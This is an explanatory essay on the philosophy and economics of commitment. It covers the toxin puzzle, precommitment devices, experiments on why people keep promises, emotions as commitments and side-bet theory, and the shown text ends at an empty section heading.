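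Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, objects that these conditions make intentions too hard to drop. Joe may intend to go to Mars and then, on learning what the training involves, decide that he would rather not. He has neither reached Mars nor discovered that he never could, yet he seems entitled to change his mind. Cohen and Levesque also allow an agent to drop a goal when the reason for adopting it no longer holds. Singh doubts that this helps Joe, who may still want to be in the history books. It does allow Clara to drop her intention, because her only reason was the money and that reason disappears at 10 a.m. She can foresee this at midnight, so she faces the original problem again. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) points out that Cohen and Levesque left these other reasons for dropping a goal largely unanalysed.

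The strict version has a stranger consequence, which Creel and colleagues trace to a later criticism by Singh. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody pursues a goal forever. Suppose an agent has a persistent goal, never comes to believe that it is impossible, and is never wrong when she believes she has achieved it. She must eventually give it up, and she can do so only by achieving it, so the goal will come true even if she does nothing about it. Creel and colleagues repair the theory by also assuming that agents do not put off acting indefinitely.

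Singh describes this kind of commitment as internal. The agent is committed to his own intentions, "by himself, as it were", and owes nothing to anyone else. The commitment holds against distraction, minor changes and the temptation to keep rethinking, but it normally ends if the agent sees a clear and lasting reason to stop, and nobody else has to agree. A strategic commitment, by contrast, has to hold when the agent would otherwise want to abandon it.

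### How often people do what they intend

People who intend to exercise do so more than people who don't intend to, but they may also be fitter or have more time, so experiments are better evidence of how much intentions affect behaviour. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or comparison group, strengthened the treated group's intentions, and measured both groups' later behaviour. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. In experiments on physical activity, Rhodes and Dickau (2012) found that intentions rose by 0.45 standard deviations and behaviour by only 0.15.

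So stronger intentions tend to produce more action, though much less than the change in intention might suggest. Even these figures may overstate the effect of intentions, because some treatments could have changed behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching people how to do what they were encouraged to do.

More specific intentions seem to work better. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of "implementation intentions", plans of the form "if I am in situation Y, I will do Z", and found that they improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations. These plans impose no penalty and remove no options. They help people who still want to reach the goal but might forget to start or get distracted on the way. Clara won't forget the toxin, and deciding in advance to drink it at three o'clock in the kitchen would give her no more reason to do so.

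### Allowing the side bet

In Kavka's story, the person's son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests making irreversible arrangements that give her an independent incentive to drink the toxin. She could sign an agreement to donate everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink it, or hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. The lawyer in the family then finds that the contract forbids such arrangements.

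If the contract allowed a bet, much less drastic terms would be enough. For example, Clara could agree before midnight to forfeit a sum of money if she failed to drink.

| Forfeit | Afternoon payoff if she drinks | Afternoon payoff if she does not | What she will do | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$10,000 | $0 | Not drink | $0 |
| $5,000 | −$10,000 | −$5,000 | Not drink | −$5,000 |
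| $50,000 | −$10,000 | −$50,000 | Drink | $990,000 |

With $50,000 at stake, Clara will want to drink when the afternoon comes. She knows this at midnight, so she can intend to drink, and the scanner will detect an ordinary intention. Any forfeit above $10,000 would have the same effect, and she would never have to pay it. A forfeit of $5,000 would leave her worse off than no forfeit at all. She still wouldn't drink, so she couldn't form the intention, and she would lose the $5,000 without winning the million.

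The bet also has to remain in force after the money arrives in the morning. Clara would then pay up to $10,000 to be let off, and the other bettor, like the house buyer's third party, would gain by accepting. If she foresees this at midnight, she no longer expects to drink and the puzzle returns. The danger here comes from Clara herself, whereas in the house buyer's case it came from the seller. This is presumably why the son, who also suggests a promise, says she should make it to someone who would not release her.

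Kavka had to forbid these arrangements because any of them would give Clara a reason to drink, and with that reason she could form the intention. The same kinds of arrangement bound the negotiators in Schelling's examples. Without them she lacks robustness, because nothing would hold her to the plan after 10 a.m.

The hypnotist is a less familiar case. If hypnosis could make Clara certain to drink, it would do so without changing her options or incentives. Game theorists who define commitment as a change in one's own payoffs would have to exclude it. The working definition can include it, since she would have chosen to be hypnotised and the result would be reliable. Some people think strong emotions keep people to a course of action in a similar way.

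### Ulysses and the locked savings account

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his men's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him more tightly if he begs them to let him go. When he begs, they tighten the ropes.

Unlike Clara, Ulysses has no trouble forming an intention. He has a strong reason to sail past the island, and it will be just as strong when he gets there. But he expects the song to overpower him, so he has his crew tie him to the mast to make his intention irrelevant. He also guards against renegotiation, because the only people who could release him can't hear the song and have instructions to treat a request for release as a reason to keep him tied.

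The economist Robert Strotz used the story in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), an early analysis of time inconsistency. A person's choices are time-inconsistent when the plan that is best today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to act. Suppose a saver counts any pleasure that isn't immediate at half its value. On Friday, she can spend some money on something worth 100 to her, or leave it for a month and have something worth 150. On the Monday before, both pleasures are in the future, so she compares 50 with 75 and plans to wait. On Friday, she compares 100 with 75 and spends the money.

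Strotz described two ways someone who foresees this might respond. She can "precommit" by arranging on Monday that she won't be able to spend the money on Friday. Or she can choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. Ulysses precommits, which Bratman calls successful self-management but not self-governance, because Ulysses isn't governing himself while the Sirens sing.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested whether ordinary savers want such an arrangement in a field experiment called *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*. They and a bank in the Philippines created an account from which clients could not normally withdraw money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so its main attraction was the restriction. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered the account to 710 of them, selected at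 random, and 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 81 percentage points more in the group that received the offer than in the control group.

That comparison is between everyone who was offered the account, including those who turned it down, and people who were not offered it. This avoids the bias of looking only at those who chose to lock up their money, who may have been keener savers anyway. The figure measures only money held at that bank, though, and some of it might otherwise have been saved elsewhere.

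In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested something closer to Clara's bet. They offered smokers in the Philippines an account in which to deposit their own money for six months. Depositors who then failed a urine test lost the money to charity. Only 11% of the smokers accepted, but the group offered the account was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference remained in a surprise test at 12 months. If the offer helped only those who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

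People can also choose a forfeit that is too small. John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied a savings product in the Philippines whose clients promised to make regular deposits and set their own penalty for stopping. The offer increased average savings considerably, yet 55% of the clients defaulted. John thinks many had chosen penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems. Like Clara with a forfeit of $5,000, these clients paid for a device that did not bind them.

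### Whether anyone has to be watching

Ulysses and the saver both need other people, but only as enforcers. Ulysses isn't trying to influence the Sirens, who will sing whether or not he is tied up, and the saver isn't trying to impress the bank. It is therefore unclear who the observer is supposed to be.

The observer may be the same person at a different time. Bratman (1999) writes in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* that organised activity depends on people being able to predict their own actions. A saver who has arranged to pay for a course in June needs to know in January that the money will still be there. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) adds a still later self, who looks back at how the self that formed the intention and the self that acted were related. On that account, this later self has the role that fellow conspirators have in a commitment between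 people.

How much the later self needs to know depends on the device. A soft device works only if the person it is meant to restrain knows about it. The smoker must remember his deposit, because a forfeit he has forgotten gives him no reason to refuse a cigarette. Hard devices work without that knowledge. The ropes would hold Ulysses even if the song made him forget why he was tied up, and the bank will refuse an early withdrawal whether or not the saver remembers the date she chose. Only someone who relies on the result needs to know about a hard device, as Ulysses does when he decides that it is safe to listen.

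## A promise in a trust game: what giving one's word adds

Clara could also have promised somebody that she would drink the toxin. A promise is easier to arrange than a forfeit because it takes only words, but game theorists have usually expected little from it for the same reason. A promise that nobody can enforce leaves the payoffs unchanged, as Ann's announcement did in chicken.

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, used a game between two strangers to test what a promise adds. Player A chooses Out, which ends the game, or In, which leaves the outcome to player B. B then chooses whether to have a die rolled on A's behalf.

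| Choices | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Out | $5 | $5 |
| A chooses In, B chooses Don't Roll | $0 | $14 |
| A chooses In, B chooses Roll | $12, or $0 if the die shows 1 (average $10) | $10 |

Both players do better on average with In and Roll than with Out. But a B who cares only about money will choose Don't Roll, so A should stay out. If A ends up with nothing, she can't tell whether B chose Don't Roll or the die came up 1.

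The players were students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In one version of the experiment, nobody could communicate. In another, each B could write anything he liked to A on a sheet of paper before she chose.

| | No messages | B could write to A |
|---|---|---|
| A chose In | 56% | 74% |
| B chose Roll | 44% | 67% |
| Both | 20% | 50% |

Messages from A to B had no such effect. Only 39% of the Bs who could receive a message chose Roll, so contact between the players was not enough to produce the effect.

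A gets $10 on average if B rolls and nothing if he doesn't, so In is worth more to her than Out only if she thinks the chance of Roll is above 50%. Without messages, 44% of Bs chose Roll, and with messages, 67% did. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which Out paid $7 each, which raises A's threshold to 70%. In that version, only 49% of the Bs who could write chose Roll, but 83% of those who had promised to roll did.

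In the two versions together, 79% of the Bs who promised chose Roll, compared with 33% of those who could write but made no promise. This 46-point gap probably overstates the effect of promising, because people who intend to roll anyway have less reason to avoid promising. As with the savings accounts, it is safer to compare everyone who had the chance to write with everyone who didn't. That chance raised the rate of Roll by 22 points when Out paid $5 and by 24 when it paid $7.

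### Guilt or a given word

Charness and Dufwenberg think that many Bs kept their promises to avoid feeling guilty. In their model, B's guilt depends on how much he thinks he has disappointed A. If B thinks A gave a probability of t to his rolling, he thinks she expected $10t on average. She gets nothing if he doesn't roll, so he would disappoint her by $10t. If each dollar of her disappointment feels to him like losing g dollars, his guilt would feel like losing $10gt, and he rolls if that is more than the $4 he would gain by not rolling. With g at 0.5, he rolls if he thinks A was more than 80% confident that he would.

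On this theory, guilt works like a forfeit that grows with A's confidence in B. B knows that his promise makes A more confident, so he expects to feel guiltier if he breaks it. As the theory predicts, among Bs who had a chance to write, those who chose Roll put A players' confidence at 73% on average, while those who chose Don't Roll put it at 45%.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, offered another explanation for this pattern. Perhaps people just dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects. Someone who plans to roll, for this or any other reason, may then assume that other people expect him to.

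Vanberg separated the two explanations by switching partners. Pairs of students in Jena exchanged messages, and most promised to roll if they got the chance. The computer then chose one of each pair to decide, and in half of the pairs it replaced the other with someone from a different pair. The decider knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier conversation, but the new partner didn't know she had been switched. If her original partner had promised to roll, she therefore expected about as much as the decider's original partner did, although the decider had promised her nothing. If people keep promises to avoid disappointing others, the switch should not affect whether they roll for a partner who has received a promise.

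It made a large difference, but an experiment fifteen years later gave the opposite result. *Promises and partner-switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2023) used Vanberg's method in the original trust game with 226 students in Rome. The table shows how often people who had made a promise chose Roll.

| The promiser's partner | Vanberg | Di Bartolomeo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The person he made the promise to | 73% | 74% |
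| Someone who had a promise from another player | 54% | 70% |
| Someone who had no promise from anyone | 52% | 59% |

People in Vanberg's Jena experiment kept their own promises but paid little attention to promises their partner had received from someone else. In Rome, people treated a partner who had received someone else's promise almost as well as a partner to whom they had made a promise, which fits the guilt theory. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the form of communication explains the difference. The students in Jena wrote back and forth, and either might have to decide, so they could agree that each would roll if the other would. In Rome, B sent one message and A could not reply. People may honour an agreement for its own sake but keep a one-sided promise mainly to avoid letting someone down. This is a guess made after seeing the results, and the experiments also differed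 in other ways.

The two motives can also work together. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, asked people about imaginary situations and found that they cared more about not disappointing an expectation if a promise had created it. People may also differ in which motive matters more. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Guilt aversion and moral commitment*, found that guilt affected men more and moral commitment affected women more.

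### Who makes promises

The bottom row of the table shows that in Rome, 59% of Bs who had made a promise rolled for a new partner to whom nobody had promised anything, compared with 39% of Bs who had made no promise. Neither group owed that partner anything, so the gap probably reflects the kind of people who choose to make promises.

Ismayilov and Potters, in *Promises as commitments*, also found that people who had made a promise were more trustworthy than those who had not, even when the experimenters didn't deliver the message to the other player. They first thought this showed that a promise binds its maker whatever its effect on the recipient, but later argued that cooperative people are simply more likely to promise.

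If promises only revealed who was already cooperative, making everyone send a message should not increase cooperation. Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026), in *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, tested this online with 3,003 people in the United States. In their game, five players decide in turn whether to pass or take. The game ends as soon as someone takes. That player gets 10 points if they are first in the order, 20 if they are second, and so on up to 50, while the others get 5 each. If all five pass, each gets 30. In some versions, players can tell the player before them what they will do.

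| | Promised to pass | Kept that promise | All players who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | – | – | 61% |
| Message compulsory | 81% | 78% | 69% |
| Message optional | 60% | 81% | 64% |
| Message optional, at a cost of 5 points | 27% | 82% | 60% |

Only compulsory messages raised cooperation by more than chance could easily explain. When players could stay silent, 29% did, and most of these took. When everyone had to send a message, players made many more promises to pass and kept them almost as often as when messages were optional. So promising seems to change what some people do, as well as revealing what they already intended.

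The high rates of promise-keeping are less impressive than they look, because only the fourth and fifth players would gain by taking when everyone else passes. The second player, for example, can take 20 points but gets 30 if everyone passes, so he has no reason to break his promise if he trusts the others. Only the fourth and fifth players are therefore making what game theorists call a strategic promise, while the others are closer to giving an assurance.

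### What a promise creates

Philosophers have been more interested in why people ought to keep promises than in how often they do. Michael finds the standard account in the obligation tradition. On this account, once Susie tells Jennifer she will pick up the children from school and Jennifer acknowledges this, Susie owes it to Jennifer in particular. Susie also has obligations, such as paying her taxes, that do not come from any promise.

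John Searle, T. M. Scanlon and Margaret Gilbert explain the obligation to keep a promise differently. For Searle, promising is a speech act by which the speaker takes on an obligation. Even saying "yes" can be a promise if the context makes clear that the speaker is accepting an obligation. Scanlon emphasises the assurance a promise gives. If I deliberately lead you to count on me, knowing that you want to be able to, I wrong you by letting you down without a good reason. For Gilbert, a promise jointly commits the two people, and neither can end the commitment alone.

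Scanlon's explanation resembles the guilt theory, and Gilbert's resembles the idea that Vanberg's students were honouring an agreement. But the experiments can't show which philosopher is right. They measure what moves people to keep promises, and a person who feels no guilt about breaking a promise is still obliged to keep it.

On the standard account, the other person must acknowledge the assurance. Ederer and Stremitzer (2018), in *Moral Intuitions of Promise Keeping*, tested whether people feel less bound by a promise that doesn't arrive. A computer delivered only some of the players' promises and told the senders which ones had arrived. In a game where players could choose how much to give, 73% gave something if their promise had arrived and 53% if it had not. In an all-or-nothing game the rates were 46% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Promisers in the study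 were also much less likely to keep their word to someone who had explicitly refused to promise the same in return.

### Feeling committed without a promise

Michael accepts that the standard account describes typical promises well, but thinks it misses much of what people experience as commitment. In an example he adapts from Gilbert, Polly and Pam smoke and talk on a balcony every afternoon, though they have never agreed to do this. One day Pam waits and Polly doesn't come.

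On the standard account, Polly had no commitment to Pam. Yet she might feel that she owed Pam an explanation, especially if they had shared breaks for two or three years rather than two or three weeks. She might also feel worse if Pam had to climb five flights of stairs to reach the balcony. Michael and his colleagues asked people to imagine being in Pam's place, and found that the length of the habit and the effort involved affected how annoyed they would be and how strongly they thought Polly should apologise.

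An obligation created by a promise either exists or doesn't, but the feeling of commitment comes in degrees, as does the probability that Polly will turn up. After three years of Polly's visits, Pam can reasonably expect her and may plan her afternoon around it. On the working definition, however, it is hard to say what Polly's commitment consists of, because she kept going to the balcony but performed no single act that made her later visits likely.

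### Guarantees and obligations

An army that burns its bridge makes a fight almost certain, but it has no obligation to the enemy to fight. If the soldiers found a ford and slipped away, the enemy might be surprised but couldn't accuse them of breaking their word. Fileva gives another example. Gail wants to convince Henry that she won't read a letter she has just received, so she throws it into the fire. If she had promised not to read it, Henry would have had to trust her, but he doesn't need to once the letter has burned.

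A promise can also create an obligation while providing hardly any guarantee. Suppose that a friend who has missed the last five lunches promises to come to the sixth. He is as obliged to come as a reliable friend would be, and he owes you an apology if he doesn't. But if his promise raises the chance that he comes from 30% to 40%, you would be unwise to order for him.

The two also differ in how they end. You can release your friend from his promise by telling him not to bother, but Henry can't restore Gail's letter by saying he no longer minds if she reads it. Michael adds that being able to ask for release doesn't always help, because both asking and refusing can be awkward.

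### Two promises that nobody believed

In Fileva's example, Fred knows that Jane feels unwell, so he promises to bring her a newspaper on his way home to save her from going out. Jane thinks he is absent-minded, so she goes out and buys one herself. Fred remembers and comes home with a second newspaper. He has kept his promise but failed to achieve what he made it for. Fileva takes this to follow from Schelling's view that the purpose of commitment is to influence what other people expect.

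Her other example is meant to make that view less convincing. Pete commits himself to being faithful to Laura, who doesn't believe him and leaves. He spends the rest of his life writing poetry and music for her, stops himself from falling in love with anyone else, and dies whispering her name. Fileva thinks that Pete did, in an important sense, succeed in making a commitment.

It would be strange to say that Pete had never committed himself. But Fileva also considers the stronger idea that people succeed in committing themselves "always and only" when they do what they committed to. That would mean that a couple who took out a mortgage and lost their jobs ten years later had never made a commitment. It would also mean that nobody could tell whether a commitment existed until it was too late to rely on it. Pete's case is also unusual as a promise because Laura rejected his assurance, so on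 the standard account it is doubtful that he owed her lifelong faithfulness. His commitment looks more like a very firm intention.

The strategic answer is better for someone who has to decide whether to rely on a promise, but it treats Fred and Pete too much alike. Suppose that Fred remembers errands like this six times out of ten, and that staying in would save Jane an effort worth 2 to her if he remembered but leave her 8 worse off than going out if he forgot. She should then stay in only if she is more than 80% sure that he will remember. She was right to go out, even though he remembered this time. Fred's promise was too weak to be a commitment under the working definition.

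Pete's guarantee was strong, and Laura misjudged it. If he had given her good evidence that she refused to consider, the guarantee was legible and the mistake was hers. If all she had was his word, which an unfaithful man would also have given, it was not legible, because she had no way to tell Pete from such a man.

### What can back a promise

A promise therefore amounts to a commitment if something makes the promiser likely to keep it and the recipient can tell. Conscience is sometimes enough to make people keep a promise. *Promises on the go* reports a field experiment at a German cafeteria in which 63% of students kept a promise to pay back at least half of €4 they had received, although breaking it had no foreseeable consequences for them. In a comparison group who simply chose whether to return money, 22% did. The form of the promise may matter too. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and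 Dufwenberg (2008) replaced free-form messages with a ready-made promise that B could send or not, and it worked much less well.

In *Promises, image concerns, and excuses*, Grubiak (2025) tested how much promise-keeping depends on what others will think. Pairs of students could promise each other to choose £6 each rather than £10 for themselves and nothing for the other person. Before choosing, a player had to solve 15 counting puzzles. If the computer cut the player off before the end, it made the choice at random. In one version, players had five minutes, far more than anyone needed, so a selfish result was clearly the player's own choice. In the other, the computer could interrupt at any second, so a player who chose the £10 could let the partner think the computer had chosen it.

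Players learned which version they were in only after exchanging promises. Among those who exchanged promises and finished the puzzles, 24% broke their word when they had no excuse and 51% when they had one. A promise that relies on reputation is thus more likely to be broken when breaking it can look like bad luck. Still, about half the promisers kept their word even when they had an excuse, while only about a fifth of players chose the generous option when they couldn't communicate.

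The law can add a penalty for breaking a promise. Ederer and Stremitzer point out that people may keep a contract because they fear sanctions or because they feel bound. But a court has to be able to tell when someone has broken a contract, and in the trust game it could observe only whether A ended up with nothing, not whether B rolled.

Suppose B signs a contract to pay a penalty F whenever A gets nothing. If he doesn't roll, he always pays and is left with 14 − F. If he rolls, he pays one time in six and keeps 10 − F/6 on average. Rolling is better for him if F is more than $4.80, so above that amount A can trust him to roll without knowing anything about his conscience. At a penalty of $5, an honest B loses about 83 cents on average through bad luck, but he still does much better than the $5 he would get if A stayed out.

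Without a contract, recipients have to judge how likely a promise is to be kept. In the experiment by Casal and colleagues, players who received a promise to pass put the chance that the sender would keep it at 66% to 70% on average, whereas senders kept such promises about 80% of the time. The recipients gave promises some weight but slightly underestimated how often they were kept. A 75% chance that a promiser will roll is enough for A to choose In when Out pays $5, but the lender who needed to be 91% sure of repayment would still want a contract.

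## Weddings, tattoos and strong feelings: must a commitment be chosen?

Many of the promisers in the trust game kept their word out of conscience, although none of them had chosen to have one. If guilt can make a later action likely, so can anger or love, and people don't usually choose those feelings either. Yet the working definition requires a commitment to be a voluntary act.

Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, compare three imaginary attackers. The first thinks an attack is the best way to get what he wants, including security for his family. The second is outraged at how his people have suffered and longs for revenge. The third has recorded a video announcing his plan, and he and his family would become outcasts if he backed out. People would ordinarily call all three committed. But the first might give up the attack if he found another way to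 make his family secure, and the second might falter at the critical moment. Fessler and Quintelier think the third is the most likely to follow through.

They don't count the man with practical aims as committed at all. The angry man has a subjective commitment because he values the course of action for itself, and bad feelings would be the only consequence of abandoning it. The man with the video has an objective commitment because he has changed his circumstances so that abandoning the course of action would have bad consequences for him even if his anger fades. Reputation counts as objective because it depends on other people. A promiser who worries about gossip is objectively committed, while one who would feel guilty even if nobody found out is subjectively committed.

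### How feelings lead to binding acts

Subjective commitments often produce objective ones. Suppose a man in love buys an engagement ring. According to Fessler and Quintelier, American custom is to spend a quarter of one's annual salary on the ring, so if he earns $40,000, it costs $10,000. He can't take it back if he changes his mind, and he would need another $10,000 to propose to someone else with a similar ring.

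The engagement ring seems to have replaced American women's right to sue a man who broke off an engagement, often for large sums. Fessler and Quintelier cite research by Margaret Brinig, who found that rings became common only after, in the first half of the twentieth century, state legislatures repealed the laws allowing these suits. People already knew about rings but needed them less while the courts enforced proposals.

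A wedding adds witnesses, who learn that the couple have taken on new duties, and a standard ceremony makes those duties clear. This matters because people are more willing to punish a breach if they expect others to join in. Fessler and Quintelier predict that the larger the audience, the more moved a bride and groom will feel, because they sense that the audience makes their vows harder to break.

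Anger can bind people in a similar way, but with worse results. A man who shouts a threat in front of a crowd will lose face if he doesn't carry it out. If his opponent shouts back, both have bound themselves, perhaps without either meaning to. Neither can easily retreat, and a trivial quarrel can end in serious violence.

Nuestra Familia, a Californian prison gang, gives higher status to members with more visible tattoos. A man who chooses a tattoo on his face or neck can't pass as an outsider when gangs fight, so rival gangs do much to enforce his commitment by treating him as an enemy whether or not he still feels loyal.

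Fessler and Quintelier also cite a 1968 study of utopian communities by Rosabeth Moss Kanter. The communities that lasted longer tended to be those whose members gave all their property to the group and publicly renounced outside ties. Both practices make it harder to leave. They may also have deterred all but the most enthusiastic from joining, so we can't tell from the study how much of the difference came from binding members and how much from selecting them.

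### A temper that pays

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that people can gain from emotions that make them act against their interests. Guilt may stop someone from cheating when she could get away with it, and anger may make her pursue a thief when she would be better off letting him go. If other people can see that she has these emotions, they will be more likely to trust her and less likely to rob her.

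A game in *Credible Threats* (2025) shows how this could work. Max can share some money with another player or grab most of it. If he grabs most of it, the other player can accept what is left or punish him by leaving both with nothing.

| What happens | Max gets | The other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Max shares | 7 | 13 |
| Max grabs, the other accepts | 17 | 3 |
| Max grabs, the other punishes | 0 | 0 |

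Iris is calm and cares only about money. If Max grabs, she will accept 3 rather than take nothing, so he grabs. Rosa has a temper. Letting Max get away with grabbing would feel worse to her than losing 3, so she would punish him. If Max knows this, he shares, because sharing gets him 7 and grabbing gets him 0. Rosa gets 13, 10 more than Iris, without having to punish him.

Max doesn't need to be certain that the other player will punish him. If he estimates the chance at r, grabbing gives him 17(1 − r) on average. Sharing is better if r is above 10/17, or about 59%.

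Rosa's temper helps her only if people notice it. Suppose some of the people she meets recognise it and share, while the rest grab. She gets 13 from those who recognise it and nothing from the others, whereas Iris gets 3 from everyone. Rosa does better than Iris on average if more than 3 in 13 people, about 23%, recognise her temper.

### Faking a temper

Looking angry without being angry would be better still, as long as not too many people do it. If Iris can imitate Rosa perfectly, she gets 13 from everyone she fools and 3, rather than nothing, from everyone else. But Max has a reason to share with angry-looking people only if more than 59% of them really would punish him.

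Frank replied that emotions are hard to fake. Some signs of emotion, such as blushing, are difficult to produce at will. Building a reputation for having a temper takes many displays of it, some of them against the person's own interests, and someone who is pretending has to concentrate and will sometimes slip up.

Genuine anger may do better than faked anger even if faking lowers a person's payoff only slightly. Suppose that nine people in ten share with anyone who looks angry, and the tenth always grabs. Rosa gets 11.7 on average. Iris gets 12 before any loss from pretending, because she accepts 3 from the person who grabs. If pretending lowers her payoff by more than 0.3 per meeting, Rosa does better. But Frank did not expect fakes to disappear, because when nearly everyone is genuine, few people bother to check, and fakes can go undetected.

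Fessler and Quintelier are not convinced that this is enough when the stakes are high. Spies rehearse their roles and keep them up for years because the reward is worth the trouble. Even someone who never planned to deceive anyone may meet an exceptional opportunity to cheat. By then she can't recover whatever she put into building a good reputation, so she only has to weigh what she would gain by cheating against what she would lose in future trust.

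That argument is strongest against people who behave well only for their reputation. A person who really feels guilt still has a reason not to cheat when the opportunity comes, though the guilt may be too weak to stop her. Fessler and Quintelier's other point, that feelings can change, is harder to answer. A man who sincerely declares his love today may not feel it next year. They think observers can usually check external constraints more easily than feelings, so someone who wants others to rely on her feelings should add an external constraint, as the man with the ring does.

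### Anger, gratitude and evolution

Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, developed a similar theory in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). His version emphasises feelings that respond to what someone else has done. Anger backs a threat because it makes a person want to retaliate, and gratitude backs a promise because it makes her want to return a favour. Hirshleifer later distinguished this "reactive" commitment from the "pre-emptive" kind, in which a player gains by moving first. The driver who throws away the steering wheel makes a pre-emptive commitment, while Rosa's is reactive because she responds to what Max does.

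*The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) argues that biologists have paid too little attention to this idea. Most theories of how cooperation evolved rely on relatives helping each other or on people meeting repeatedly. But hunter-gatherers are about as closely related to their group members as chimpanzees are to theirs, and don't meet them more often, so these theories have trouble explaining why humans cooperate so much more. Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that humans cooperate more because of the situations they face. People plan and work together over time, which gives one person a chance to exploit what another has already done.

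In one version of the trust game, money doubles when one person hands it to a stranger, so both can gain if the stranger is known to have a conscience.

In another example, one person proposes how to divide €4, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A responder known to refuse anything below €2 will get €2, while one who accepts any positive amount may get only €1. Here commitment only gives the responder a larger share of the same €4. It can also drive partners away, because people choosing whom to deal with would avoid a responder who is quick to take offence, whereas they would look for a stranger with a conscience.

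Akdeniz and van Veelen admit that a person who only seemed committed could do better than one who was. They set this problem aside and point to evidence that people reject unfair offers and return money. This evidence supports half of Frank's theory by showing that people act against their financial interests, but it doesn't show how well others can tell who will do so.

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse edited *Evolution and the Capacity for Commitment* (2001), a collection about whether natural selection shaped the ability to make and judge commitments. His work separates commitments backed by contracts from those that depend on emotion and reputation. He later wrote in *Altruism & Social Selection* that commitment explains only some special kinds of altruism. He now prefers the theory that generous people do well because others want them as partners. On that theory, being generous could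 benefit people even if it never committed anyone to a threat or a promise.

Whichever theory is right, Rosa did not choose her temper. Fessler and Quintelier refuse to call emotions commitment devices, because that would split a person into a strategist who uses the feelings and someone else who has them. If Rosa was born with her temper, she would punish Max anyway, so telling him is a warning. She makes a commitment if she does something that makes her more likely to punish him, such as repeating the threat in front of her friends. She might also work herself into a rage on purpose. Schelling listed becoming obsessed as a way to commit, along with filing a lawsuit and speeding up before a junction.

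### Side bets that nobody decided to make

In 1960 the sociologist Howard Becker used Schelling's house buyer to explain why people stick to the same job or way of life. He argued that people become committed when they link other interests to what they are doing, as the buyer linked $5,000 to the price of the house. He called these links side bets, and argued that people often make them simply by belonging to an organisation.

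Suppose a teacher gains $2,000 in pension rights each year and would lose them all if she left, and moving to another job would be worth $15,000 to her. After seven years, leaving would cost her $14,000, so she should go. After eight, it would cost her $16,000, so she should stay. She is now bound to her job, though she never decided to bind herself.

The evidence for Becker's theory is mixed. *Becker's Side-Bet Theory of Commitment Revisited* (1997) discusses a combined analysis of 50 studies that found little support for it, but also severe weaknesses in how earlier researchers had measured commitment. *Life's chances and choices* compares a successful and an unsuccessful solicitor and finds some support for the theory. It also finds that people keep going partly by rationalising their situation afterwards. If so, the teacher may stay after the eighth year because of her pension and tell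 herself that teaching was always her vocation.

According to Fontaine (2024), in *Behavioral consistency in economics and sociology*, economists treated commitment as a decision to bind oneself, while sociologists saw it more as the result of social forces acting on people's decisions. Both disciplines came to define it as closing off some courses of action and behaving consistently over time, whether or not anyone intended this.

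The teacher's case shows that "voluntary" is ambiguous. She chose to take the job and to return each September, but not in order to be bound. It seems natural to say that she has become committed to teaching, which describes her position, but odd to say that she committed herself to it, which describes something she did. A head teacher planning next year's timetable can rely on her commitment without caring how it came about. But Schelling's theory is about deciding how to influence other people, and someone making that decision can only use what they can do on purpose.

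### Bound by somebody else

Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, goes further and argues that commitments need not be self-imposed. Her subject is constitutions. The philosopher Jon Elster once suggested that an electorate uses a constitution to bind itself, as Ulysses used the ropes. He later called this a mistake, partly because constitutions may bind other people instead. Most citizens had no say in writing the constitution they live under. Rothwell thinks Elster gave up the idea too soon, because he assumed that every real commitment is self-imposed.

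She points out that we often say people are committed to things they did not choose. Someone who believes everything in the Bible, and believes it says the world was made in six days, is committed to a six-day creation whether he likes it or not. Parents commit their children to dull events, and managers sign contracts that their staff have to carry out. Sam Shpall, the philosopher she mainly argues against, thinks neither other people nor the world can commit you to anything. On his view, even the believer became committed by holding the beliefs he started from.

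Rothwell's examples show that a person can be bound by what somebody else did, but the working definition can cover most of them, because it allows one person to commit to another person's later action. When a mother promises that her son will come to a party, she makes the commitment, and his attendance is what she has committed to. Similarly, the people who write a constitution can make a commitment that later citizens carry out.

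Rothwell also wants to treat requirements as a kind of commitment, and writes that a person is always committed. Such a broad view makes it hard to separate commitment from other kinds of pressure. Fessler and Quintelier say that a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint is coerced, not committed, because he did nothing to change his own options. That difference matters to anyone who deals with him later, because if he had arranged the constraint himself, people could learn something from it about what he wanted and whether he might do it again.

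### Predictable people

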